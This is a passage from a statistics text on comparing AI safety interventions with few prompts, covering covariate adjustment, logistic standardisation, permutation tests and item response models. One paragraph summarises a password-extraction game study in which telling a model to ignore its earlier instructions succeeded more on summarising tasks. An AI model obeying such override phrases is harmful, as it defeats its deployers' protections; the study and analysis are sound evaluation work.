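Stratification treats all the prompts in a group as equally difficult. Regression can instead use each prompt's baseline unsafe rate, meaning its unsafe rate on the reference model, so a prompt with a baseline rate of 45% need not be treated as equal in difficulty to one with a rate of 95%. Statisticians call this covariate adjustment. A covariate here is any property of a prompt that is known without using the responses under comparison.

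### Subtracting the predictable part

Let *Y* be 1 if a response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let *X* be the prompt's baseline rate. The simplest adjustment replaces each outcome with

*Y* − θ(*X* − *X̄*),

where *X̄* is the average baseline rate over all the prompts and θ is the slope, meaning how much the unsafe rate rises for each point of baseline rate. The team then compares the arms' averages as usual.

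In the first example, where 30 easy and 30 hard prompts have baseline rates of 10% and 60%, the overall average is 35%. By chance, the baseline rates average 30% in arm A and 40% in arm B. The slope fitted to the responses is exactly 1, so the adjustment raises A's unsafe rate from 30% to 35% and lowers B's from 40% to 35%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −22 to +22 points, almost the same as with stratification, because a baseline rate with only two values contains the same information as two strata.

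The variance of an adjusted outcome is

Var(*Y*) − 2θ Cov(*X*, *Y*) + θ² Var(*X*).

This is smallest when θ = Cov(*X*, *Y*)/Var(*X*), the ordinary regression slope. Substituting that value leaves Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Y*.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Standard error left | Unadjusted prompts needed to match 60 adjusted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 66 |
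| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 80 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 118 |

A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach with one response per prompt, because no baseline rate can predict response noise. Even if the team knew each prompt's difficulty exactly, the correlation would be 0.52 in the example and 0.58 if difficulty were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Collecting more responses per prompt raises this ceiling. With five responses to each of the 60 prompts in a split design, the example's standard error is 8.0 points without adjustment and 4.7 with it, again assuming the difficulties are known exactly. Adjustment therefore helps most when the team has reduced much of the response noise by averaging.

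### Control variates and CUPED

The same subtraction is standard in computer simulation, where it is called a control variate. To estimate the average of one random quantity more precisely, the analyst subtracts a correlated quantity whose average is known. A randomised comparison doesn't need the known average, because the baseline rate has the same expected value in both arms and that value cancels out of the difference.

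Technology companies use control variates in online experiments, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced CUPED, a method that takes the covariate from data collected before the experiment. For example, a user's activity in the weeks before the test predicts their activity during it. In experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, CUPED cut the variance by about 50%, which gave the same statistical power with half the users or in half the time.

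A halved variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The correlation is likely to be lower in a safety comparison with one response per prompt, for the reason given above. In both settings, though, the covariate has the advantage that the intervention cannot have affected it, because it was measured on something that had not received the intervention.

### Noisy baseline rates

A baseline rate based on a few reference responses is only a rough measure of difficulty. Its reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between prompts. With *m* reference responses per prompt,

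reliability = *V* / (*V* + *W*/*m*),

where *V* is the variance in difficulty and *W* the average response noise. The squared correlation with the outcome shrinks in proportion to the reliability.

If difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, so the reliability is *m*/(*m* + 2). The table assumes that the compared responses have the same unsafe probabilities as the reference responses. The last column shows the result if the team skips the regression and subtracts the whole baseline rate (θ = 1).

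| Reference responses per prompt | Reliability | Change in variance, fitted slope | Change in variance, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | −11% | +33% |
| 4 | 2/3 | −22% | −17% |
| 10 | 5/6 | −28% | −27% |
| Difficulty known exactly | 1 | −33% | −33% |

With a single reference response, subtracting the whole baseline rate adds more noise than it removes. A fitted slope avoids this because noise in the baseline rate flattens the slope, so the regression subtracts less.

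The flatter slope also means the adjustment corrects only part of an imbalance. In the first example, ten reference responses give a reliability of 0.79, so the adjustment typically removes about 8 of the 10 points of false gap. The estimate is still right on average over all random splits, but calling it fully corrected for difficulty would be inaccurate.

Whether regression on the baseline rate removes more variance than stratification depends on how difficulty is distributed. If difficulty is spread evenly, two equal strata remove at most 25% of the variance even with perfect labels, which is less than regression removes with ten reference responses. If prompts come in two kinds, as in the example, splitting the ten-response baseline into "easy" and "hard" removes slightly more variance than fitting a straight line to it (24% against 22%).

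### Freedman's objections and Lin's reply

Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, criticises the practice of adjusting randomised experiments by regression. He uses Jerzy Neyman's model, which, applied to safety tests, assumes that each prompt has one fixed response under A and another under B, and that only the assignment is random. Unlike textbook regression, the model doesn't assume that outcomes follow a straight line with independent errors. Freedman concludes that adjustment is likely to cause bias and that the usual variance calculations can't be trusted.

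Adjustment can also make an estimate less precise, however large the sample. This can happen when one arm is larger than the other and difficulty affects the unsafe rate more under one intervention. Suppose a service sends 100 of 1,000 live requests to A and 900 to B, and half the requests are hard. A has an unsafe rate of 20% on both easy and hard requests, while B has a rate of 10% on easy requests and 60% on hard ones. The table gives the standard error of the difference in unsafe rates when the team knows every request's difficulty.

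| Analysis | Standard error |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.3 points |
| Regression with one slope for both arms | 4.8 points |
| Regression with a separate slope for each arm | 4.3 points |

The common slope comes almost entirely from B, which has 90% of the data. Applying it to A subtracts a pattern that A's responses don't have, and A's small arm already contributes most of the noise.

Lin (2013) replies in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* that these problems are minor or easy to fix in large enough samples. The main fix is to give each arm its own slope by regressing the outcome on the arm, the centred baseline rate *X* − *X̄* and the product of the two. The coefficient on the arm is the adjusted risk difference. In large samples, this estimate is at least as precise as the unadjusted one, even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. Robust standard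 errors, which don't assume equal noise for every prompt, give valid intervals. When the arms are equal in size, a common slope is also safe in large samples.

Readers often drew stronger conclusions from the critique than its mathematics supported. In a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, Lin writes that people interpreted it as showing that adjustment is a bad idea, and that it strongly influenced political science and criminology. His paper quotes a 2010 claim that random assignment does not justify any regression with covariates.

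Freedman showed that randomisation alone doesn't guarantee that regression adjustment improves an estimate, and Lin showed that the right regression does provide that guarantee as the sample grows. A team with 30 prompts per arm can't rely on Lin's large-sample result, but adjustment won't necessarily make its estimate worse. The slope is estimated from the same responses that it adjusts, so some bias can remain if the interventions really differ. If the interventions are identical and the arms are equal in size, the bias is exactly zero, because swapping the labels A and B reverses the sign of every adjusted estimate and both assignments are equally likely.

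The remaining bias is also avoidable. Lowe and colleagues use an estimator that predicts each case's outcome from a model fitted without that case. For safety tests, the steps are:

1. Leave out one prompt, fit a model to the others, and predict the left-out prompt's unsafe rate under A and under B.
2. Average the two predictions and subtract the result from the prompt's actual outcome.
3. Repeat for every prompt, then compare the arms.

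With equal assignment probabilities, the estimated risk difference is

(2/*N*) × [sum of the remainders in arm B − sum of the remainders in arm A],

where *N* is the number of prompts in both arms together. Because a prompt's prediction doesn't depend on its own assignment, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however poor the model. The estimated variance is (*E*_A + *E*_B)²/*N*, where *E*_A and *E*_B are the typical (root-mean-square) prediction errors in the two arms. The guarantee assumes a separate coin toss for each prompt. With an exact 30–30 split, the other 59 assignments reveal the last one, so it holds only approximately.

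### How many covariates 60 prompts can support

Every extra covariate gives the regression another slope to estimate, and the error in that slope adds noise. The table shows how much useless covariates would inflate the variance with 30 prompts per arm, assuming the covariates are independent and normally distributed.

| Covariates | One slope for both arms | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | +2% |
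| 3 | +6% | +6% |
| 5 | +10% | +11% |
| 10 | +21% | +28% |
| 20 | +54% | +125% |

Adjusting for one baseline rate loses almost no precision and could remove a quarter of the variance. Ten covariates, each with a common slope, must together explain about 18% of the variance before they improve precision, and the baseline rate already accounts for most of what they could explain. For a few dozen prompts, one good measure of difficulty is usually enough, perhaps with one or two other properties that the team has strong reason to expect to matter.

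Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, should have even fewer coefficients when unsafe responses are rare. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. The first example has 21 unsafe responses, enough for two coefficients, one for the arm and one for a baseline rate. Statisticians have criticised the rule as too crude, but it does show that the number of prompts alone is a poor guide to how many coefficients a model can support.

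### Standardisation for safe-or-unsafe outcomes

A straight line can predict an unsafe rate below 0 or above 100%. This matters less than it seems, since the adjusted risk difference doesn't depend on the line being correct. Still, a logistic model may fit better when difficulty varies widely. It sets the log-odds of an unsafe response to

α + β × (1 for arm B, 0 for arm A) + γ*X*.

Standardisation converts the fitted model back into a risk difference:

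1. Fit the model to all the responses.
2. Predict the unsafe probability of every prompt under A, including the prompts that ran only under B.
3. Predict every prompt under B in the same way.
4. Average each set of predictions over all the prompts and subtract.

In the first example, the fitted model predicts 10% for easy prompts and 60% for hard ones under either intervention. Averaging over the 30 easy and 30 hard prompts gives 35% under both, so the standardised difference is zero.

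The fitted coefficient β describes something else. Take the example from the previous section in which each arm has 15 easy and 15 hard prompts, with unsafe responses to 1 easy and 6 hard prompts under A and to 2 easy and 12 hard ones under B. The logistic model predicts:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| Hard prompts | 42.7% | 77.3% |
| Average | 23.3% | 46.7% |

The coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.6 between prompts of equal difficulty, while the odds ratio between the two average rates is 2.9. They differ because odds ratios are non-collapsible. The standardised risk difference is 23.3 points, which equals the raw difference, as expected when there is no imbalance in difficulty to correct.

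Freedman's *Randomization does not justify logistic regression* addresses this problem by averaging the model's predictions. This works even when the model is wrong because, in a logistic regression with an intercept and a term for the arm, the average prediction in each arm always equals that arm's observed unsafe rate. In large samples, a poor choice of covariates then reduces precision but doesn't bias the risk difference.

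The standard error must be for the difference between the averages, not the coefficient. The team can calculate it with a robust formula or by bootstrapping each arm separately, although the bootstrap is unreliable when there are few unsafe responses.

### When an arm has no unsafe responses

If one arm produces no unsafe responses, the logistic coefficient β has no finite estimate, a problem called separation. The fit keeps improving as β moves towards infinity, and the software may stop at an arbitrary, very large value with a very large standard error. With a true unsafe rate of 5%, an arm with 30 prompts has a 21% chance of producing no unsafe responses.

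Models with a separate difficulty effect for each arm fail more easily. With 15 easy prompts per arm and an unsafe rate of 10%, there is a 37% chance that at least one arm has no unsafe response to an easy prompt. This is a good reason to use a common difficulty effect when a small prompt set is split equally between arms, although Lin's large-sample guarantee favours separate effects.

A penalised fit, which discourages extreme coefficients, always gives a finite answer. The best-known version, Firth's method, amounts in a comparison without covariates to adding half an unsafe and half a safe response to each arm. If A has 0 unsafe responses out of 30 and B has 6, the estimated odds ratio is

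(6.5 × 30.5) / (24.5 × 0.5) = 16.2.

But the penalty pulls predicted probabilities towards 50%. A's predicted unsafe rate becomes 1.6% and B's 21.0%, so their average is 11.3% instead of the observed 10%. Standardising these predictions does not remove the distortion, which is small here but grows when unsafe responses are rarer. A linear adjustment avoids separation, and a team that expects very few unsafe responses may do best with the plain counts and an exact test.

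### Randomisation tests on residuals

An analyst can use the covariate in a permutation test without relying on the model's standard errors. The analyst fits a model that predicts outcomes from the baseline rate alone, leaving out the arm, and subtracts each prediction from the actual outcome. The analyst then runs the permutation test on these residuals instead of the raw outcomes.

If the interventions would have produced identical responses, the residuals don't depend on the assignment, so the test is valid even if the model is wrong. A better model increases the test's power.

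If the team in the last example had split all 60 prompts at random without stratifying, and had got its 15–15 balance by luck, shuffling the residuals would give a p-value of 0.039, compared with 0.10 for the raw outcomes. With stratified assignment, both give 0.056. Part of the difference between 0.039 and 0.056 comes from the coarser steps in the stratified test's p-values, so it doesn't show that leaving balance to luck is better.

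### Choosing the model in advance

As with strata, an analyst who chooses the covariates or the form of the model after seeing the results can steer the estimate. Lin thinks the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates are this danger and the transparency of plain averages. In the first example's set-up, if a team runs both the unadjusted and the adjusted test and reports whichever is significant, its false positive rate rises from 5% to about 7%. The rate would be higher if the team could choose among a dozen regression models.

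Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*, is probably the most developed official rule. It accepts an unadjusted primary analysis but encourages adjusting for covariates that predict the outcome, because this usually narrows the confidence interval. The trial's sponsor has to specify the covariates and the model before seeing any results by treatment group. The covariates should be few relative to the sample size, and the analysis should account for any strata used in the randomisation.

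For yes-or-no outcomes, the guidance distinguishes the effect on people with the same covariates from the average effect over the whole trial population. It says sponsors should state which one they are estimating, and describes standardisation as a suitable method for the average effect. The guidance doesn't cover adjustment by machine learning, so it is little help to a team that wants to derive covariates from prompt text.

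A safety team could follow the same rule by writing a plan of a few lines that specifies the reference model and number of baseline responses, the regression, the risk difference as the estimand, the method for the interval, and what to do if an arm has no unsafe responses. Freedman advised presenting unadjusted rates before regression results, and Lin accepts this advice. Readers can then see how much the adjustment changed the results.

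### Uses on language models

Evaluators of language models already use several kinds of covariate adjustment, though mostly for purposes other than comparing two safety interventions.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare types of attack. The data come from an online game in which players try to extract a secret password from a language model. A randomised version of the game collected about 280,000 prompts from over 15,000 players. It randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks for the model, and randomised the order of three of the six levels of defence.

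Players chose each attack after seeing a description of the defence, so the attacks were not random. The defences also differed in strength. On GPT-4 with the open-ended chatbot task, 20% of attackers failed to beat a weak system prompt, against 93% for a long and detailed one. A type of attack that players mostly try on weak defences will therefore look effective. To correct for this, Pfister and colleagues in effect apply standardisation. They estimate each attack type's success rate for every combination of model and defence level, then average those rates over the same mix of combinations for all types.

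After the adjustment, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked much better when the model's task was to summarise a text than when it was an open-ended chatbot. If that claim is right, the success rates were about 0.5 for summarising and 0.2 for the chatbot, but the text prints the two numbers in the opposite order. This adjustment is harder than the ones described so far because it has to remove bias from the players' choices. It succeeds only if model, task and defence are the only things that influence both the choice of attack and its success. Skilled players may well prefer different attacks, and the analysis doesn't account for skill. In a randomised comparison of two interventions, by contrast, leaving out a covariate only reduces precision.

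*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes its covariates from earlier rounds of evaluation. Companies often test successive versions of a model on similar prompts, so they accumulate far more old results than new ones. After correcting for unreliable human labellers, HERO compares the features of the current prompts with the historical averages. For example, if the current sample contains more long prompts than usual, and long prompts score worse, HERO adjusts the new score upwards. It can adjust a single model's score or the difference between two models' scores.

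A safety team can easily get baseline rates from past evaluations. But HERO's adjustment treats the historical average as correct, so if users have started sending different kinds of requests, the adjustment pulls the estimate towards the old mix of prompts.

The covariates in Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, come from the model under test. They target small mathematics benchmarks such as AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so that a single answer changes the score by more than three points. Besides answering each problem, the model judges which of two solutions written by other models is better. A regression predicts from these judgements whether its own answer is correct. The score for each problem is then

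actual result − prediction from one judgement + average prediction over many judgements.

The last two terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and can only affect the variance. Thirty problems are too few to train the regression, so Dong and colleagues use an existing language model to make the predictions. That model isn't fitted to the 30 results, so it can't overfit them.

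Dong and colleagues report lower variance on three benchmarks and prove that the method helps whenever the judgements contain information about the result beyond the problem itself. They argue that this condition holds because the same model produces the answers and the judgements. That isn't obvious, because if a model answers in one conversation and judges in another, the two outputs are independent once the problem is fixed, and the judgements contain information only about how hard the problem is. By design, the formula does not remove differences in difficulty between problems. In a split comparison of safety interventions, it would probably be more useful to collect such judgements from the unmodified reference model and treat them as an ordinary baseline covariate.

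*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents LACE, a method for evaluating a large pool of responses when experts have labelled only a few. Every response also has inexpensive auxiliary signals, such as scores from an automated judge. For each category of question, LACE averages the experts' labels and corrects that average for the difference in these signals between the labelled responses and the whole pool. A judge's bias doesn't distort the corrected average, because it affects both sides of that difference equally.

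If experts label a fraction π of the pool and the signals explain a share *R*² of the variance in their labels, the labelled responses are worth

1 / (1 − (1 − π)*R*²)

times as many without the signals. For example, if experts label 60 of 600 responses and *R*² is 0.5, the 60 labels are worth about 109. Across eight benchmarks, three models and three labelling budgets, the measured gains ranged from 2.73 to 11.03 times.

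A baseline rate cannot provide gains nearly this large. A judge's score describes the actual response, so it can predict both difficulty and response noise. For the same reason, a team should not put these scores into an ordinary regression alongside the arm. If A makes responses safer, its judge scores improve too, and the regression would attribute A's benefit to the scores. LACE avoids this by comparing each model's labelled responses only with the rest of that model's responses.

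### Adjustment in a paired design

In a paired design, the average baseline rate is identical in the two arms, so adjusting for it leaves the estimate unchanged. A covariate can still help with a claim about a wider population if the team knows the baseline rates of a larger pool. Suppose it draws 60 prompts from 2,000 with known rates. If *D* is the difference in outcomes on a prompt, B minus A, the adjusted estimate is

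*D̄* − θ(*X̄*₆₀ − *X̄*₂₀₀₀),

where θ is now the slope of the difference on the baseline rate. This improves precision only if the effect of switching interventions depends on difficulty. In the earlier example where A does better on easy prompts and B on hard ones, such an adjustment removes at most 4.5% of the variance with one response per prompt. With ten responses per prompt and intervention, it removes up to 32%, and the standard error falls from 2.9 to 2.3 points.

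Adjustment can also correct for things that pairing doesn't balance, such as the order in which human testers attack two systems. In the earlier example, where testers succeed ten points more often on the second system, if 18 of 30 testers happen to attack A first, B looks two points less safe even though the systems are equally safe. Averaging the results for the two orders with equal weight removes the gap.

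The largest potential gain in a paired design comes from easily obtained signals about the responses themselves. A team could run both interventions on 2,000 prompts, score every response with an automated judge, and have experts label both responses to 60 of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues derive a version of LACE for comparing two models in this way, but their experiments test only the single-model version.

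## Estimating difficulty and safety together with item response models

An item response model puts safety and prompt difficulty on one scale and can estimate both from the same responses. Psychometricians developed these models to compare students who had answered different exam questions. In a safety comparison, the two arms correspond to the students, the prompts to the questions, and safe responses to correct answers.

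### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In his model, the probability that arm *i* responds safely to prompt *j* is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the arm's safety level and *b*ⱼ is the prompt's difficulty. Both are in logits, the unit of log-odds, and θᵢ − *b*ⱼ is the log-odds of a safe response. An arm whose safety level equals a prompt's difficulty responds safely half the time. One logit above the difficulty, it does so 73% of the time, and three logits above, 95%.

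The difference θ_A − θ_B is the log odds ratio between the arms on prompts of equal difficulty, and it is assumed to be the same for every prompt. Adding 1 to every safety level and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences on the scale are meaningful. The team has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the reference model's safety level to 0.

### The first example on the logit scale

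In the first example, 30 easy prompts drew safe responses 90% of the time and 30 hard ones 40% of the time. If the reference model has these same rates and a safety level of 0, the easy prompts have a difficulty of −log(0.9/0.1) = −2.20 and the hard ones −log(0.4/0.6) = 0.41.

With known difficulties, the best estimate of an arm's safety level is the value at which the expected number of safe responses equals the observed number. Arm A gave 21 safe responses to 18 easy and 12 hard prompts. A first guess of θ = 0.5 implies 18 × 0.937 + 12 × 0.524 = 23.1 safe responses, which is too many. The computer corrects the guess by

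(observed − expected) / *I*(θ), where *I*(θ) = Σ P(1 − P).

Here *I* is 4.06, so the correction is −2.15/4.06 = −0.53 and the second guess is −0.03. One more step gives 0.00.

The sum *I*(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the expected count changes with θ. The standard error of the estimate is 1/√*I*(θ).

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
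| Expected at θ = 0 | 18 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.4 = 21 | 12 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.4 = 18 |
| Estimated safety level | 0 | 0 |
| Information | 18 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.24 = 4.50 | 12 × 0.09 + 18 × 0.24 = 5.40 |
| Standard error | 0.47 logits | 0.43 logits |

Both arms have the same estimated safety level, although their safe rates differ. The standard error of the difference is √(1/4.50 + 1/5.40) = 0.64 logits, so the 95% interval is ±1.25 logits, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.29 to 3.5. When predictions are averaged over the 30 easy and 30 hard prompts, these limits correspond to a difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. Stratification gave almost the same result, an odds ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.28 to 3.6.

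The correction depends on accurate difficulty estimates. If the team gave all 60 prompts the same difficulty, A would appear 0.44 logits safer, equivalent to the unadjusted odds ratio of 1.56. If it placed the two groups 1.3 logits apart instead of the true 2.6, A would still appear 0.21 logits safer, about half of the false advantage.

### Discrimination

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*ⱼ for each prompt:

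P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))).

A prompt's discrimination, *a*, describes how sharply it separates safer systems from less safe ones. For a system one logit above a prompt's difficulty, the chance of a safe response is 62% if *a* is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Setting every *a* to 1 gives the Rasch model again.

In the two-parameter model, a prompt's information is *a*²P(1 − P). It peaks where safe and unsafe responses are equally likely, and it grows with the square of the discrimination, *a*. At that peak, one prompt with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as sixteen with a discrimination of 0.5. This makes the model attractive for shortening tests, but it also makes errors in the discriminations more harmful, because a few prompts can dominate the result.

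### Why two arms cannot calibrate the prompts

Estimating the prompts' parameters is called calibration, and a comparison of two interventions produces far too little data for it. With 60 prompts, the two-parameter model has 60 difficulties, 60 discriminations and two safety levels. Fixing the scale's zero point and unit removes two of these unknowns and leaves 120. A paired design with one response per prompt and arm provides 120 responses, and a split design provides only 60.

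Even the simpler Rasch model exaggerates the difference between arms if the software fits a separate, unconstrained difficulty for every prompt. In the second invented data set, which is paired, 10 prompts drew an unsafe response only under B and 3 only under A. The fit would give an odds ratio of (10/3)² = 11.1, although the data support 10/3 = 3.3. For each of these 13 discordant prompts, the best-fitting difficulty lies halfway between the two arms' safety levels. Each arm is then only half the difference away from the prompt, so the estimated difference in log-odds must be twice as large to explain the same 10–3 split. More prompts do not correct this, because each one adds another difficulty to estimate.

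In a paired design, the analyst can avoid estimating difficulties altogether. Under the Rasch model, if exactly one arm responds unsafely to a prompt, the probability that it is B is

exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)).

The prompt's difficulty cancels out. Setting this probability equal to the observed 10/13 gives a difference of log(10/3) = 1.20 logits. The standard error is √(1/10 + 1/3) = 0.66, which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 0.9 to 12. McNemar's test relies on the same cancellation, since it also uses only the discordant prompts.

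A split design has no discordant prompts, so the difficulties must be estimated from other data, most naturally the unmodified reference model's responses again. With ten reference responses per prompt, 35% of the easy prompts in the example would have no unsafe responses, and their estimated difficulty would be minus infinity. A prior on the difficulties keeps these estimates finite. If the team assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution with the example's mean of −0.90 and standard deviation of 1.30, the most plausible difficulty for a prompt with no unsafe responses in ten is −2.36, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of 8.6% on the reference model.

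The prior pulls all difficulties towards the average, so the correction removes only part of a chance imbalance, as it does when a regression uses a noisy baseline rate. The interval also has to allow for calibration error. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating difficulties from *m* reference responses per prompt increases the variance of the difference by a fraction 1/*m*. With ten responses per prompt, the standard error in the example would rise from 0.64 to 0.67 logits.

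Repeated responses from one reference model give only one log-odds per prompt, so the team can't use them to separate discrimination (*a*) from difficulty (*b*). Estimating both requires many models with different safety levels.

### Calibration on 192 models

The largest calibration so far is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected one response per prompt from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 prompts, and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark.

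The estimated discriminations were unstable even with this many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They chose the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of it remained in the other. Without priors, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. With priors on the discriminations and on the prompts' intercepts (−*a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ), 68% and 76% remained.

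The losses are a form of selection bias. If a prompt happens to divide a group of models perfectly, with every safer model passing and every less safe one failing, its estimated discrimination is infinite. Choosing the prompts with the highest estimates therefore includes many whose estimates are high by chance. The priors make these estimates less extreme, but the top prompts still lost about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination.

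Two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models give different answers on whether discriminations are worth estimating. The two-parameter model has the better AIC, which favours predictive accuracy, on all eight benchmarks. The Rasch model has the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to BIC's penalty, since the two-parameter model adds 200 to 1,300 discriminations per benchmark while only about 170 models provide data. They also point out that the fitted discriminations vary roughly tenfold within each benchmark. This is good evidence that prompts differ in discrimination, but it doesn't show that a small team can estimate the differences well enough to use them. For a few dozen prompts, the Rasch model with difficulties from reference responses is the safer choice.

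Calibrated difficulty and discrimination values also depend on the models used to estimate them. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn against treating these values as intrinsic properties of a prompt. A team comparing two fine-tunes of one model may therefore learn more from repeated responses by that model than from published values based on a hundred unrelated models.

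### Complete data and incomplete data

When both arms answer every prompt, the Rasch model always ranks them in the same order as their raw numbers of safe responses. Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if an arm's response to prompt *j* is safe and 0 if it is not. The probability of all the arm's responses together is

exp(θ Σ*x*ⱼ − Σ*x*ⱼ*b*ⱼ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − *b*ⱼ)).

The estimate of an arm's safety level θ depends on its responses only through their total, Σ*x*ⱼ. It is the θ at which the expected total equals the observed one. Both arms have the same prompts, so the expected total rises with θ in the same way for both. The arm with more safe responses therefore gets the higher estimate, regardless of whether its failures were on easy or hard prompts.

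The two-parameter model can reverse the ranking because it replaces the plain total with the weighted total Σ*a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. In the second data set, B has seven more unsafe responses than A. Suppose the 3 prompts that drew unsafe responses only under A have a discrimination of 2, and the 10 that did so only under B have a discrimination of 0.5. A then loses 6 points on these prompts and B loses 5, so the model ranks B as safer. A fourfold difference in discrimination is well within the range that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, but they also found errors that large in estimates made without priors, so a team that reports such a reversal would have to defend the weights.

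The benefit of the Rasch model therefore comes when the arms answered different prompts. This happens in split designs, in runs with missing results, and when separate teams test interventions on their own prompt collections. In the last case, a reference model that has answered both collections can link them. If no system has answered prompts from both collections, the difference in safety between the interventions cannot be estimated, because adding the same constant to B's safety level and to the difficulty of all B's prompts changes none of the predictions.

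Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated how badly plain averages can rank systems when some results are missing. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true order (1 means a perfect ranking), averaged over 20 runs. Coverage is the share of system–task pairs with results.

| Simulated setting | Coverage | Plain averages | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
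| Language tasks | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

These results overstate the model's advantage. Kang generated the responses from the same two-parameter model that he then fitted, so its assumptions held exactly. He also arranged the gaps so that the averages would be misleading. A weak security product called "Fake Secure" faced only easy attacks, while the best security product faced mostly hard ones. Each product had 500 simulated results for every type of attack it faced, so response noise hardly mattered, unlike in a comparison on 60 prompts.

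The simulation confirms that the two methods agree when coverage is complete and that systems that avoid hard tests get better averages. It doesn't show that an item response model is the best remedy, because it compared the model only with a plain average, not with stratification or regression.

### Mixed models with random prompt effects

Many statistical packages fit the Rasch model under another name, as a logistic mixed model. For two interventions it is

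log-odds of a safe response = μ + β*z* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ*z*,

where *z* is 1 for arm B and 0 for arm A. The coefficient β is B's safety level minus A's. Each prompt has a random effect *u*ⱼ, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed, and a second random effect *v*ⱼ, which lets the intervention's effect differ from prompt to prompt. Both come from normal distributions with a mean of zero and standard deviations that the software estimates. If every *v*ⱼ is zero, this is the Rasch model with a normal prior on the difficulties. Because the software estimates one standard deviation for difficulty instead of 60 separate values, it avoids the doubled difference described above.

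How much the data can support depends on the design:

- In a split design with one response per prompt, the random effects achieve nothing by themselves. The software can't tell a hard prompt from an unlucky response, so the team has to include the reference model's responses in the same fit.
- In a paired design with one response per prompt and arm, the data consist of four counts with a fixed sum, which means three free numbers. The average safety level, the difference between the arms and the spread of difficulty use up all three, and nothing remains for estimating how much the intervention's effect varies.
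- With several responses per prompt under both interventions, the software can estimate all the terms.

The prompt-by-intervention term *v*ⱼ matters most for claims about a wider population of prompts. Suppose the team collects ten responses to each of the 60 prompts under each intervention. The standard error of β from response noise alone is about 0.14 logits. If the intervention's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the correct standard error for the wider population is about 0.2 logits. A model without *v*ⱼ would give an interval roughly 30% too narrow.

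In its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, NIST estimates generalized accuracy using mixed models with a random effect for each question. These models require more assumptions than averages do, but they give narrower intervals when they fit the data well. They also provide useful estimates of each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned, which is another reason to measure difficulty by testing AI models instead of asking people.

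The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. The language models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Results on the tables task varied more between questions than those on the logic task, but less across repeated answers to the same question. A safety team could use the same breakdown to decide whether it needs more prompts or more responses per prompt.

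The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a Bayesian version for small and expensive evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) groups prompts within subject areas and draws each group's parameters from a common distribution. This moves estimates based on few results towards the average of similar groups, an effect statisticians call partial pooling.

One of their examples is close to a comparison of interventions. They tested how reasoning effort affects success on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Each task has its own random effect, and the effect of reasoning effort can differ by model and by three levels of task difficulty, but not by individual task. This compromise would also suit a small safety comparison, where there might be enough data to estimate separate effects of the intervention for easy and hard prompts but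 not for each prompt.

Most GAIA tasks either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues drew each task's success rate from a Beta distribution. Safety prompts may show the same pattern if a model always refuses some requests and never refuses others.

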